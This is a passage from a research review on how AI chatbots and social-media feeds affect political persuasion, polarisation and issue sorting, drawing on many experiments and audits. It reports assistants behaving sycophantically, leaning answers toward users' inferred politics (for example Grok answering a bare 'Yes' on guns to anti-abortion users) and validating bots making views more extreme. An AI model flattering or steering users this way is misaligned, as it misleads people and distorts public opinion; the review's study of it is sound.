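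The second experiment, with 838 people, was about reducing immigration. It compared GPT-4o with human persuaders and with a written list of arguments. Walter gave the same list to the AI and the humans, and each persuader earned a $1 bonus for moving their partner's opinion. The written list moved people toward the middle the most and the humans moved them the least. The humans' effect was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences between the three methods. This result is less favourable to AI than Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that a conversation persuades more than a short message, perhaps because the shared list removed much of the AI's usual advantage in information. The AI slightly increased people's belief that their opponents shared their moral values, while the other two methods reduced people's understanding of their opponents.

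Walter's second experiment did not include a group that saw no arguments. This matters because extreme answers tend to drift back toward the middle, as they did in the conspiracy experiment. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) shows the size of this drift. Hruschka and Appel asked 1,035 Americans about Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy on 11-point scales, then had GPT-4o-mini argue against each person's view on the issue where it was most extreme. A control group chatted about firefighters.

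Across their two experiments, the counterarguments brought people about 0.3 points closer to the middle than the firefighter chat did. But the reported averages imply that the control group also moved toward the middle, by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points, without hearing any political arguments, so Walter's second experiment probably overstates the effect of all three methods. The first doesn't have this problem, because both of its groups should have drifted equally.

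Hruschka and Appel also varied the bot's conversational style. A receptive version hedged its claims and acknowledged the user's view, and in some conversations it also asked questions to signal attention to the user. A blunt version did none of this. The blunt version and the one that asked questions reduced issue polarisation almost equally, by 0.28 and 0.27 SD. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes another experiment that kept the arguments constant and changed only how the bot presented them. In that experiment, opposing arguments shifted people's views by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

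The bot's manner did affect how people felt about those who disagreed with them. In Hruschka and Appel's first experiment, people who had talked to the receptive bot were 0.55 SD warmer toward their opponents than those who had talked to the blunt one. They were no warmer than people who had chatted about firefighters, so the difference seems to have come from the blunt bot making people colder. The same conversation can apparently reduce issue polarisation and increase affective polarisation.

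What the AI argues also seems to matter more than what the user argues. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 527 Americans argued either for their own opinion or, as devil's advocates, against it. Most debated a chatbot that argued against whichever position they took, while 58 wrote an essay instead. People who defended their own view moved about 0.2 SD further toward the other side than the devil's advocates did, and the difference in how they rated the two parties' supporters also shrank by about 0.2 SD more. The researchers had expected the opposite, because classroom studies had found that playing devil's advocate reduces polarisation.

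This makes sense because users who defended their own opinion heard the AI argue against it, while devil's advocates heard the AI defend what they already believed. Devil's advocates did become slightly better at taking other people's perspectives during the two weeks after the chat, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis.

### Arguing one side to everybody

In an early experiment from 2024, Jillian Fisher, Katharina Reinecke and colleagues had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from either ordinary ChatGPT or a version with a liberal or conservative bias. According to the University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views*, members of both parties leaned toward the bias of the chatbot they had used. If everyone used the same biased assistant, it would therefore move both parties in the same direction.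 The researchers measured only immediate effects, according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*.

The parties may not move equally far, though. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on two proposals, a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. In their first study, with 12,988 people, the bots argued against the minimum wage proposal and for the tuition proposal, whatever the person's view. In their second, with 6,157 people, the bots argued against each person's existing view. Relative to a placebo group, bots arguing for a proposal (the Democratic position) won over an average of about 21 per cent of its opponents, while bots arguing against a proposal persuaded only about 10 per cent of its supporters to drop their support.

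To see how such an asymmetry affects the gap between the parties, suppose that 80 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans support a higher minimum wage. Arguments in favour convert 20 per cent of the opponents who hear them, arguments against convert 10 per cent of the supporters who hear them, and people who hear their own view don't change. The last column shows the correlation between party and opinion, assuming the parties are the same size.

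| What the AI argues | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Gap | Correlation with party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 0.50 |
| For the policy, to everybody | 84% | 44% | 40 | 0.42 |
| Against the policy, to everybody | 72% | 27% | 45 | 0.45 |
| Against each person's own view | 76% | 41% | 35 | 0.36 |
| For the usual position of each person's party | 84% | 27% | 57 | 0.57 |

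When the AI argues against each person's view, the gap shrinks by 30 per cent, the sum of the two conversion rates. Rates of 15 and 15 per cent would narrow it just as much. The difference between the two rates affects where the parties end up, and overall support rises from 55 to 58.5 per cent even though the AI argues with everyone equally.

When the AI argues only one side, arguments for the policy narrow the gap by 10 points and arguments against it by only 5, because the former persuade twice as large a share of opponents as the latter do of supporters. Both narrow the gap because most opponents are Republicans and most supporters are Democrats. The narrowing also depends on asking a yes-or-no question, which can't register stronger support among Democrats who already back the policy. A finer scale might show them becoming more enthusiastic, which would keep the gap from closing.

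In the last row, the gap grows by only 7 points because most people already agree with their party. An AI would soon have few people left to persuade, which would limit how far it could divide the public this way.

The table assumes that opponents of the policy are equally persuadable in both parties. But Democrats who oppose a higher minimum wage are probably easier to win over than Republicans who do. If so, arguing for the policy would narrow the gap less than the table suggests. The asymmetry might not be general either. Chen and colleagues didn't randomly assign the bot's position in the second study, so the people who heard Democratic arguments were different from those who heard Republican ones. Conservatives who take surveys on Prolific, the company that supplied the participants, might be unusually open to persuasion, or the two proposals might be unusual. The study also measured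 support for the proposals, not polarisation.

### Agreeing with the user

Chatbots often tell users what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The clearest evidence that this can make people more extreme comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 Americans on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Chatbots instructed to validate the user's opinion made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots did the opposite.

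The third experiment, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, tested facts and validation separately. Some bots gave facts that supported or contradicted the user's view, and others simply agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts caused most of the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. So a chatbot could flatter people without polarising them if it gave them balanced facts.

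Other experiments have found that AI agreement has little effect on people's confidence in their views. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* (2026), GPT-4 supported or challenged people's views on issues such as housing and immigration, or discussed something non-political. The 1,968 participants became less confident when it challenged them, but no more confident when it supported them. Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, report what appears to be the same experiment. They found that confidence fell by about 4 percentage points and that the loss was still present 10 to 21 days later. This doesn't show that the two sides moved closer together, because a voter who goes from 95 to 91 per cent sure about rent control may still want the same policy.

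Walter's validating control bot also left the gap between liberals and conservatives unchanged, but it was instructed to stop people from changing their minds, not to make them more extreme.

One reason for the asymmetry is that people have more room to move toward the middle than away from it. Hruschka and Appel's participants started about 4.1 points from the middle on their most extreme issue, out of a maximum of 5, so a chatbot that agreed with them could have moved them less than a point further out. People have also usually heard the arguments for their own side already, so a chatbot that agrees with them has less to teach them.

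*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. Its 1,510 participants made decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, and whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 per cent inflation. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting with an AI for a few minutes. The ordinary chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but people who had leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 SD closer together than without a chat.

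Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push choices apart instead. The likeliest explanation for the result is that even a flattering chatbot mentions a few things the user hadn't thought of. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, choices were no closer together or further apart than without a chat. The findings may not apply directly to politics, because only one of the 30 decisions was about public policy, and most people know far more arguments about guns than about an unfamiliar investment problem.

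### Conversations with no side to argue

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested chatbots that had not been instructed to persuade, which is the usual situation when people discuss politics with a chatbot. The study involved 4,088 Americans, six models and 65 policy proposals on taxes, benefits, energy, voting rules and the behaviour of AI chatbots. Participants used the model as a discussion partner for about ten minutes, except for a control group of roughly a quarter, who chatted about travel.

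The researchers chose these proposals because earlier *deliberative polls* had used them. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced material, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and then give their opinions again. Hewitt and colleagues treat the opinion changes in these polls as a standard for healthy influence. On average, the AI conversations moved opinions in similar directions to the polls.

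The effects on polarisation were less similar. After the AI conversations, the standard deviation of people's answers on a 0–10 scale rose by 0.11 for the questions on US politics and 0.10 for those on chatbots. After the deliberative polls, it fell by 0.13. The rise from before to after the AI conversations was statistically significant, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07). If discussing the issue had no effect on the spread of opinion, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. This is only weak evidence of polarisation, but it doesn't rule polarisation out, as the control group had only about 85 people for each of the 12 topics.

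The average gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls, but rose by a negligible 0.03 points after the AI conversations (p = 0.71). This comparison isn't randomised, since the polls involved different people in different years, with more preparation. The polls might do better because participants meet people from the other party and hear why they disagree, whereas chatbot users mostly hear about whatever they thought to ask.

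### Warmth toward the other party

An AI can also play a member of the other party. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, ran five studies with 3,960 Americans. In one, Democrats spent ten minutes asking a chatbot playing a Republican about environmental policy. Afterwards they gave Republicans an average warmth rating of 29 out of 100, compared with 17 among Democrats who had debated cats versus dogs with a chatbot or played *Space Invaders*.

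The bot didn't have to be especially likeable, because the Democrats started with such a bad impression of Republicans. In another of the studies, Democrats wrongly thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products. Real Republicans averaged 3.7 on a 5-point scale of support. The Republican bot scored only 3.1, but that was still closer to the truth than the Democrats' guess.

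The conversations also slightly changed what people did. Participants could either talk to a real opponent about immigration or spend three minutes contemplating their own death. After five minutes with a bot from the other party, 67 per cent chose to talk, compared with 61 per cent without the bot. But in the final study, the effect on warmth shrank from 0.46 SD immediately after the conversation to 0.05 SD a week later, too small to distinguish from zero.

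Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, varied the bot's party and its opinion independently. Each of 1,983 participants wrote down their view on an issue they had chosen. GPT-4.1 then played a Democrat or a Republican who either agreed or disagreed with that view. Compared with talking to a bot from their own party that agreed with them, talking to a bot from the other party that agreed with them reduced people's warmth gap by 5.3 points, from an average of 47.5. Talking to a bot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly because people felt colder toward their own side.

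People's own positions didn't measurably change in any of the conversations. This counts somewhat against the claim that counterarguments narrow gaps, although a bot that expresses a different opinion in up to four exchanges may be less persuasive than one instructed to change the user's mind. After talking to an agreeable opponent, though, participants saw the parties as 9.6 points closer together on the issue. If people adopt opinions in packages because they believe the opinions belong to a party, as Converse thought, weakening this belief could eventually reduce sorting. But nearly all of the effects had disappeared a month later.

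### Could these experiments have detected sorting?

None of these experiments reported how opinions on different issues correlate. The table lists what each one measured and the data it recorded that could help show this.

| Experiment | Issue polarisation | Affective polarisation | Information relevant to sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter | Yes | Yes | Gap between liberals and conservatives on one issue |
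| Hruschka and Appel | Yes, as distance from the middle | Yes | Opinions on four issues before the chat |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes, as movement toward the other side | Yes | Opinions on two issues, two weeks apart |
| Fisher and colleagues | No | No | Effects within each party |
| Chen and colleagues | No | No | Effects on supporters and opponents of one proposal |
| Rathje and colleagues | Yes, as extremity | No | Effects on the issue discussed |
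| Sevi and Mekik | No, only confidence | No | None |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Only for choices, mostly economic | No | Ten decisions per person, few of them political |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Yes, as spread and party gap | No | Party, and several proposals within one topic |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | No | Yes | Beliefs about the other party's views |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes, for people's own positions | Yes | Beliefs about both parties' views on one issue |

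We can roughly estimate sorting by party from the correlation between party and opinion. With two parties of equal size, this is half the gap between the party averages divided by the SD of all answers. If the SD in *DeliberationBench* was 3 points and the parties started 2 points apart, the initial correlation was 0.33. If the SD then rose by 0.11 and the gap by 0.03, almost all of the extra disagreement would be within the parties, so the public would become a bit more polarised while the correlation between party and opinion fell very slightly.

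Walter's first experiment seems to be the reverse case. The average distance from the middle fell by about a fifth, and the gap between liberals and conservatives fell by 15 per cent. Because both shrank by similar proportions, ideology probably predicted opinions on Ukraine about as well after the conversations as before. An AI that only softens everyone's position reduces polarisation but leaves people sorted, because reducing sorting requires some people to switch sides, as in the minimum wage example.

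In the opening section's example, pushing people toward the extremes on issue A barely changed its correlation with issue B. Pulling them toward the middle barely changes it either, so a chatbot that successfully depolarises people on one issue could leave their views on different issues about as correlated as before.

Hruschka and Appel asked participants about four issues beforehand, so their data could be used to test directly whether the chatbot moved people's opinions on the issue discussed toward or away from the side they held on the other three. But their experiments had only about 1,000 participants in total, and the example in the opening section needed about 2,600 per group. *DeliberationBench* had more participants, but each answered questions on only one topic, so its data can't show whether opinions on taxes became better predictors of opinions on energy.

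## Assistants that adapt to the user, and users who choose their assistant

In most of those experiments, the chatbot discussed a single issue with each person. In ordinary use, people ask an assistant about many issues, and it can draw on whatever they have already told it. Suppose a user mentions that they oppose abortion. The assistant guesses that they are conservative, and when they later ask about gun laws, its answer leans toward gun rights. If the answer persuades them, the assistant has made their views on abortion and guns match better, although neither opinion influenced the other.

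This produces sorting in the same way as the opening section's example, in which people moved on one issue toward the side they already took on another. It doesn't require dynamic constraint in the user, and it isn't spillover, because the assistant argued about guns directly.

### Does a view on abortion change an assistant's answers on guns?

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems on five topics: abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, whether Nazism was evil, and pineapple on pizza as a control. The scripts for a topic differed only in the user's randomly assigned views. Each of the first three topics had five versions of the user, Nazism had two and pizza had three, and every topic also had a user who revealed nothing. Each system had 50 conversations with each version of the user on each topic.

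The user revealed their views over seven messages, asked a direct question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a straight answer. On the political topics, the user then asked the system to place them on a political scale. In the abortion conversations, the user finally asked whether people should "just have free access to guns", and again pressed twice. Two language models scored every answer from 0 to 10. An answer that set out both sides without endorsing anything counted as a refusal.

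In the table, higher scores are more liberal on both issues. A "step" is the distance between neighbouring versions of the user, such as from moderately to strongly liberal.

| System | Refused on abortion | Change in abortion score per step | Refused on guns | Change in gun score per step | Gun score, strongly anti-abortion user | Gun score, strongly pro-choice user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
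| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 0% | −0.04 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 84% | −0.01 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 63% | 0.27 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 38% | 0.07 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 46% | 0.01 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | – | 100% | – | – | – |

On abortion itself, every system that answered leaned toward the user's views. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else.

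Only Grok's answers on guns followed the user's view on abortion. When pressed on free access to guns, Grok answered with a bare "Yes" in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly anti-abortion users, in 6 or 7 per cent of those to moderately anti-abortion and undecided users, and never to pro-choice users. The estimated effect is 0.43 per step with GPT-5.5 as the only judge, but 0.11, which is not statistically significant, with Claude. GPT-5.5 scored a bare "Yes" as 0 and nearly every bare "No" as 6, while Claude scored both as 5. Counting the one-word answers directly avoids this problem and supports the finding, though the 35 per cent is only about 16 answers.

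The other systems had the information they needed to do the same. All six could correctly place users on a general scale from conservative to liberal from their views on abortion alone, and the gun question came right after this guess. In that respect, the test was likely to find an effect if there was one. But "free access to guns" is an extreme position that many gun owners reject, so the test could have missed a system that leaned slightly conservative on background checks for some users.

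Grok's small reach also limits the effect on the public. According to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 8 per cent of US adults ever use it. If Grok moved all of these users' views on guns 0.1 SD toward the position that matches their side on abortion, which is a generous assumption, a correlation of 0.30 between views on the two issues among all adults would rise to about 0.306.

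Results on the remaining topics suggest that developers' choices matter more than the systems' capabilities. All six systems followed the user's taste on pizza, including those that avoided the subject of abortion. All six condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it. On climate change, four systems' answers hardly varied, while Gemma refused to answer sceptics about half the time. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, Grok dropped from 9.6 with a user who had revealed nothing to 6.8 with a strong sceptic.

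A new release can change this behaviour. In February 2026, Grok 3 leaned toward each user's side on abortion, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. By July, Grok 4.3 still leaned toward conservative users' side but gave liberal users answers near or below the midpoint. An audit that scored refusals as 5 would have produced averages of 5.10 for the first version and 4.72 for the second, and probably missed the change.

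Two other audits found that answers followed the user's politics across many issues, but they gave the system more information about the user. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (2025) used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to store statements typical of Republicans or Democrats, then asked eight questions on unrelated topics. The answers followed the politics those statements implied, and some recommended going to church. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on 500 survey questions that divide the parties. With no information about the user, the answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 per cent of questions. When the user began "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. Identifying as progressive made little difference, perhaps because the default answers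 were already close to progressive views.

A single opinion from a user is mostly not enough for today's assistants to supply the other opinions that usually go with it, but a party label or several stored opinions can be. Assistants with memory will collect more of this information the longer people use them.

### How consistent are the models' own positions?

An assistant could supply a package without knowing anything about the user, if its own default answers all lean the same way. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. For the comparison with voters, they used 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 people, and scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1. Their measure of inconsistency is the variance of these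 scores,

$$V=1-m^2$$

where $m$ is the average score. Someone who gives only liberal answers has a variance of 0, and someone who splits evenly has a variance of 1.

The median voter's variance was 0.79, equivalent to giving about 73 per cent of answers on one side. Strong partisans averaged 0.61 and the models 0.60, both equivalent to just over 81 per cent. The models were therefore about as consistent as strong partisans, and all the models were on the Democratic side overall, with exceptions on particular issues. Mistral Large's answers, for example, were liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

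This consistency seems to come largely from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Aldahoul and colleagues tested three models before and after that training. The models started near the political centre and at least as inconsistent as the median voter, and ended up further left and about as consistent as strong partisans. The researchers had told the models to pretend to be a voter, which can itself make answers too consistent, but the answers were similar without that instruction.

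The package is much weaker in ordinary conversation. The researchers gave five newer models the users' questions from 883 real political conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. A panel of three other models rated between 64 and 80 per cent of each model's answers as neutral, and most of the rest as liberal. Mistral Large 3 had the strongest lean, with 30 per cent liberal answers and 6 per cent conservative ones.

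If a consistently liberal assistant did persuade people, a voter who is liberal on abortion and conservative on taxes would hear support on the first issue and counterarguments on the second, and might end up liberal on both. The views of a voter who started out conservative on both would become more mixed. A consistently conservative assistant would do the reverse. If either assistant moved everyone equally on both issues, the correlation between views on the two issues would not change, as in the opening section.

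Models with only a political lean may not persuade people at all. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, 1,523 Americans considered proposals on guns, immigration, policing and taxes, usually after a three-minute chat with a model. The researchers chose the most liberal and most conservative models on each topic. They told some to argue their side and others only to stay on topic.

Across both kinds of conversation, people moved 3.5 percentage points toward the model's side. All of this shift came from models instructed to argue, whose effect was 10.6 points larger than that of the others. Without such instructions, the effect was −0.2 points, and the researchers could rule out an effect as large as the smallest they had registered as meaningful. These results are not quite conclusive, because *DeliberationBench* found that ten-minute chats with models that had no instructions to persuade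 did move opinions, and a yes-or-no question can miss small changes. Still, a liberal lean in a model's survey answers appears to be poor evidence that it makes its users more liberal.

### When each side has its own assistant

Two one-sided assistants with different audiences would have a different effect from one assistant that everyone shares. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, draw on their earlier experiment, in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI models and then picked one to use, with payment for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap in choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in a later, paid one.

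To illustrate the possible effect of gaps this size, suppose a liberal assistant and a conservative assistant each move their users 0.1 SD toward the assistant's side on two issues. As before, the initial correlation between the issues is 0.30.

| Who uses which assistant | Correlation afterwards |
|---|---|
| Everybody uses the same one | 0.300 |
| Half use each, at random | 0.307 |
| People choose with a partisan gap of 10.3 points | 0.316 |
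| People choose with a partisan gap of 19.9 points | 0.324 |
| Everybody uses the one on their own side | 0.385 |

Even the larger of the two measured gaps produces little sorting after one such shift. Törnberg and colleagues are concerned that the gap could grow, through a loop with four steps:

1. People choose a model partly because its answers suit their politics.
2. Each model's users rate its answers, so models with different audiences get different feedback.
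3. Developers train each model on its own users' feedback, and the models move apart.
4. The larger differences between models give people a stronger political reason to choose one over another.

The human experiment is evidence for the first step. To test the third step, the researchers trained pairs of identical models on artificial feedback. One copy learned from an audience of 90 per cent Democrats and 10 per cent Republicans, and the other from an audience with those proportions reversed. They repeated this five times for each of three models and tested the copies on 160 new questions that divide the parties. The two copies gave different answers on 41 per cent of questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12 per cent for Mistral-7B. In every run, the copy trained on the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

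The researchers also trained the models without any questions on one policy area, such as economics and welfare, then tested them on that area alone. Qwen kept between about two-thirds and more than four-fifths of the political difference, depending on how the researchers worded the prompt. Mistral did so reliably only on economics and welfare, and GPT-OSS's results were less consistent. Feedback on some issues can therefore spill over into a model's answers on others. For Qwen, this spillover is far stronger than any the op-ed experiments found in people.

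The artificial feedback probably exaggerates this. Each simulated Democrat or Republican preferred whichever available answer was most popular in their party, so the models never learned from anyone with mixed views. The training was also deliberately strong. With weaker training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral differed on less than 4 per cent of questions. In a smaller experiment, pooling all the feedback before training cut the difference from 32 per cent to 4 per cent.

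The loop as a whole exists only in a simulation. Each of 5,000 users has a fixed political position $x_i$ between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and each of four models has a position $z_m$ that can change. In each of 100 rounds, users choose a model with probabilities that depend on

$$U_{im}=-\alpha\,|x_i-z_m|+\rho\,r_{im}$$

where $r_{im}$ is 1 if user $i$ chose model $m$ last time and 0 otherwise. A higher $U$ makes a choice more likely. Each model then moves toward the average feedback $\bar f_m$ from its users, while a second force pulls it back toward neutral:

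$$z_m(t+1)=z_m(t)+\eta\,\bigl(\bar f_m(t)-z_m(t)\bigr)-\lambda\,z_m(t)$$

| Parameter | Value in the main simulation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$, users' sensitivity to political fit | 4 | Human choices, plus an assumption about how different the models seemed |
| $\rho$, habit | 0 (1.99 in one scenario) | 71% of people returned to a model they had preferred |
| $\eta$, how fast models learn from their users | 0.05 | Training experiments, which imply 0.017 to 0.070 |
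| $\lambda$, pull toward neutral | 0.01 (0.05 in one scenario) | Assumption |
| Users' positions | Two groups centred on −0.4 and 0.4, each with an SD of 0.25 | Assumption |
| Models' starting positions | Centred on 0, with an SD of 0.075 | Assumption |

With these values, small initial differences between the models grow, and their audiences separate. The differences mostly disappear if the simulation shuffles the feedback so that each model learns from random users.

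The result depends heavily on $\alpha$, which the human experiment can't determine. The same gap in choices could mean that people care a lot about a tiny difference between models or a little about a large one. Törnberg and colleagues therefore calculate $\alpha$ under two assumptions about the size of the difference. The gap of 10.3 points gives an $\alpha$ of 1.03 or 2.07, and the gap of 19.9 points gives 2.02 or 4.03.

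A rough calculation shows which of these values would set off the loop. Suppose one model is a small distance $z$ to the right of the others. Its audience will then be about $0.41\,\alpha z$ to the right on average, since 0.41 is the average user's distance from the centre. In each round, the model gains $\eta$ times that amount and loses $(\eta+\lambda)z$, so its lead grows only if

$$\alpha>\frac{\eta+\lambda}{0.41\,\eta}\approx2.9$$

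Only the highest of the four estimates exceeds the threshold. Adding habit lowers the threshold to about 1.8, which three of the four exceed. However, people may return to a model because it suits their politics, in which case adding habit counts the same preference twice. Törnberg and colleagues likewise conclude that the human evidence is compatible with both outcomes.

The simulation can show audiences separating, but it can't show that the loop, even if it occurs, sorts the public's opinions. The simulated users never change their minds, and each has a single left–right position, so their views on different issues are perfectly aligned from the start. The fourth step is also untested in people, because nobody has yet asked real users to choose between the two copies the researchers trained.

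User feedback could instead teach a single assistant to agree with everyone. The blog post *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes how OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update and promised to rely less on short-term feedback. Such an assistant would be less likely to lose users to a partisan rival, but it could give Democrats and Republicans different answers.

### When people think the assistant is against them

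Partisans may resist an assistant they believe favours the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on a question such as whether rent control is beneficial or whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. A stronger version of this warning added a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then tried to change participants' minds over three rounds of conversation.

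Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strong warning it fell by 0.86, a 28 per cent reduction in persuasion (95 per cent interval 16 to 40 per cent). The milder warning reduced persuasion by 23 per cent (9 to 35 per cent). People who saw the strong warning wrote more and argued back more.

This limits how far a distrusted assistant can move people, but it doesn't necessarily limit sorting. Suppose a liberal assistant would otherwise move everyone 10 points to the left on several issues, but Republicans move 28 per cent less because they think it is biased against them. Democrats then move 10 points and Republicans 7.2, so distrust widens the gap between them by 2.8 points on each issue. Distrust also doesn't reduce the influence of an assistant that people believe is on their own side.

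Aldahoul and colleagues gave participants no warning and found a similar asymmetry, with people changing their views less when the model argued against their own party. They treat this result cautiously because they had predicted no difference and their pilot study had shown a difference in the opposite direction.

### Do Democrats and Republicans use different assistants?

Republicans and Democrats mostly seem to use the same assistants. EMI Research Solutions' consumer survey *From I've heard of that to I use it* found that 56 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, and that the ranking of assistants was the same across political groups. The assistants that divided partisans in Törnberg and colleagues' experiment have few users. According to Pew Research Center, 44 per cent of adults used ChatGPT in February 2026, 24 per cent used Google's Gemini,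 8 per cent used Grok and 6 per cent used Claude. Pew breaks these figures down by age but not by party, so they don't show whether Grok's users are mostly Republicans.

People sort themselves by ideology when the choice is openly political. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when participants could choose a left-leaning or a right-leaning bot to check facts, 89 per cent of liberals chose the left one and 64 per cent of conservatives chose the right one. This partisan gap of 53 points is more than twice the largest gap between existing assistants. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, new chatbots on conservative social media sites are already dividing the market, though they perform unevenly.

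However, an assistant's reputation may not match its answers. *AI's Political Architecture*, a blog post on research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, reports that Americans rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models available by late summer 2025, despite its owner Elon Musk's politics. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that by May 2026 Grok was the only model tested whose default answers did not lean liberal overall. Someone who chose Grok in 2025 for its conservative image would have got left-leaning answers until a later update.

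## Field experiments on curated feeds

Social media feeds show people political posts they didn't ask for, on many issues at once, whereas a chatbot usually discusses politics only when a user brings it up. Researchers have changed what appeared in people's real feeds for weeks or months and then surveyed their opinions. In one of these experiments, several political opinions shifted together. In others, partisans became slightly warmer or colder toward the opposing party. None of the researchers changed the posts on just one issue, so the results are much better evidence on persuasion and polarisation than on spillover between issues.

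### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X, formerly Twitter, has two feeds. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. The algorithmic feed reorders those posts, hides some and adds posts from other accounts. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it, without X's involvement. The experiment lasted about seven weeks for each person, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

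About a quarter of the participants had previously used the chronological feed, and the rest had used the algorithmic one. The researchers could therefore separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on for chronological users and switching it off for algorithmic users. The table gives both effects in standard deviations. For the political opinions, positive numbers mean a shift towards conservative views.

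| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All the political opinions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

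Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship and affective polarisation, while switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome. People who switched it on gave higher priority to issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Among them, 41 per cent lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

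These effects are far smaller than the immediate effect of a chatbot instructed to persuade, but X's algorithm had not been instructed to change views on Ukraine. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the combined measure is 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so the true effect could be only a third as large as the estimate.

### Why switching it off changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm has a lasting effect because people follow accounts it shows them and then keep following those accounts. To see what the algorithm promotes, they had several hundred participants install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, one chronological and one algorithmic. News organisations wrote 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11 per cent in the algorithmic ones. Political activists wrote 22 per cent and 27 per cent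 respectively. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feeds and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic ones, and liberal posts made up 32 and 33 per cent.

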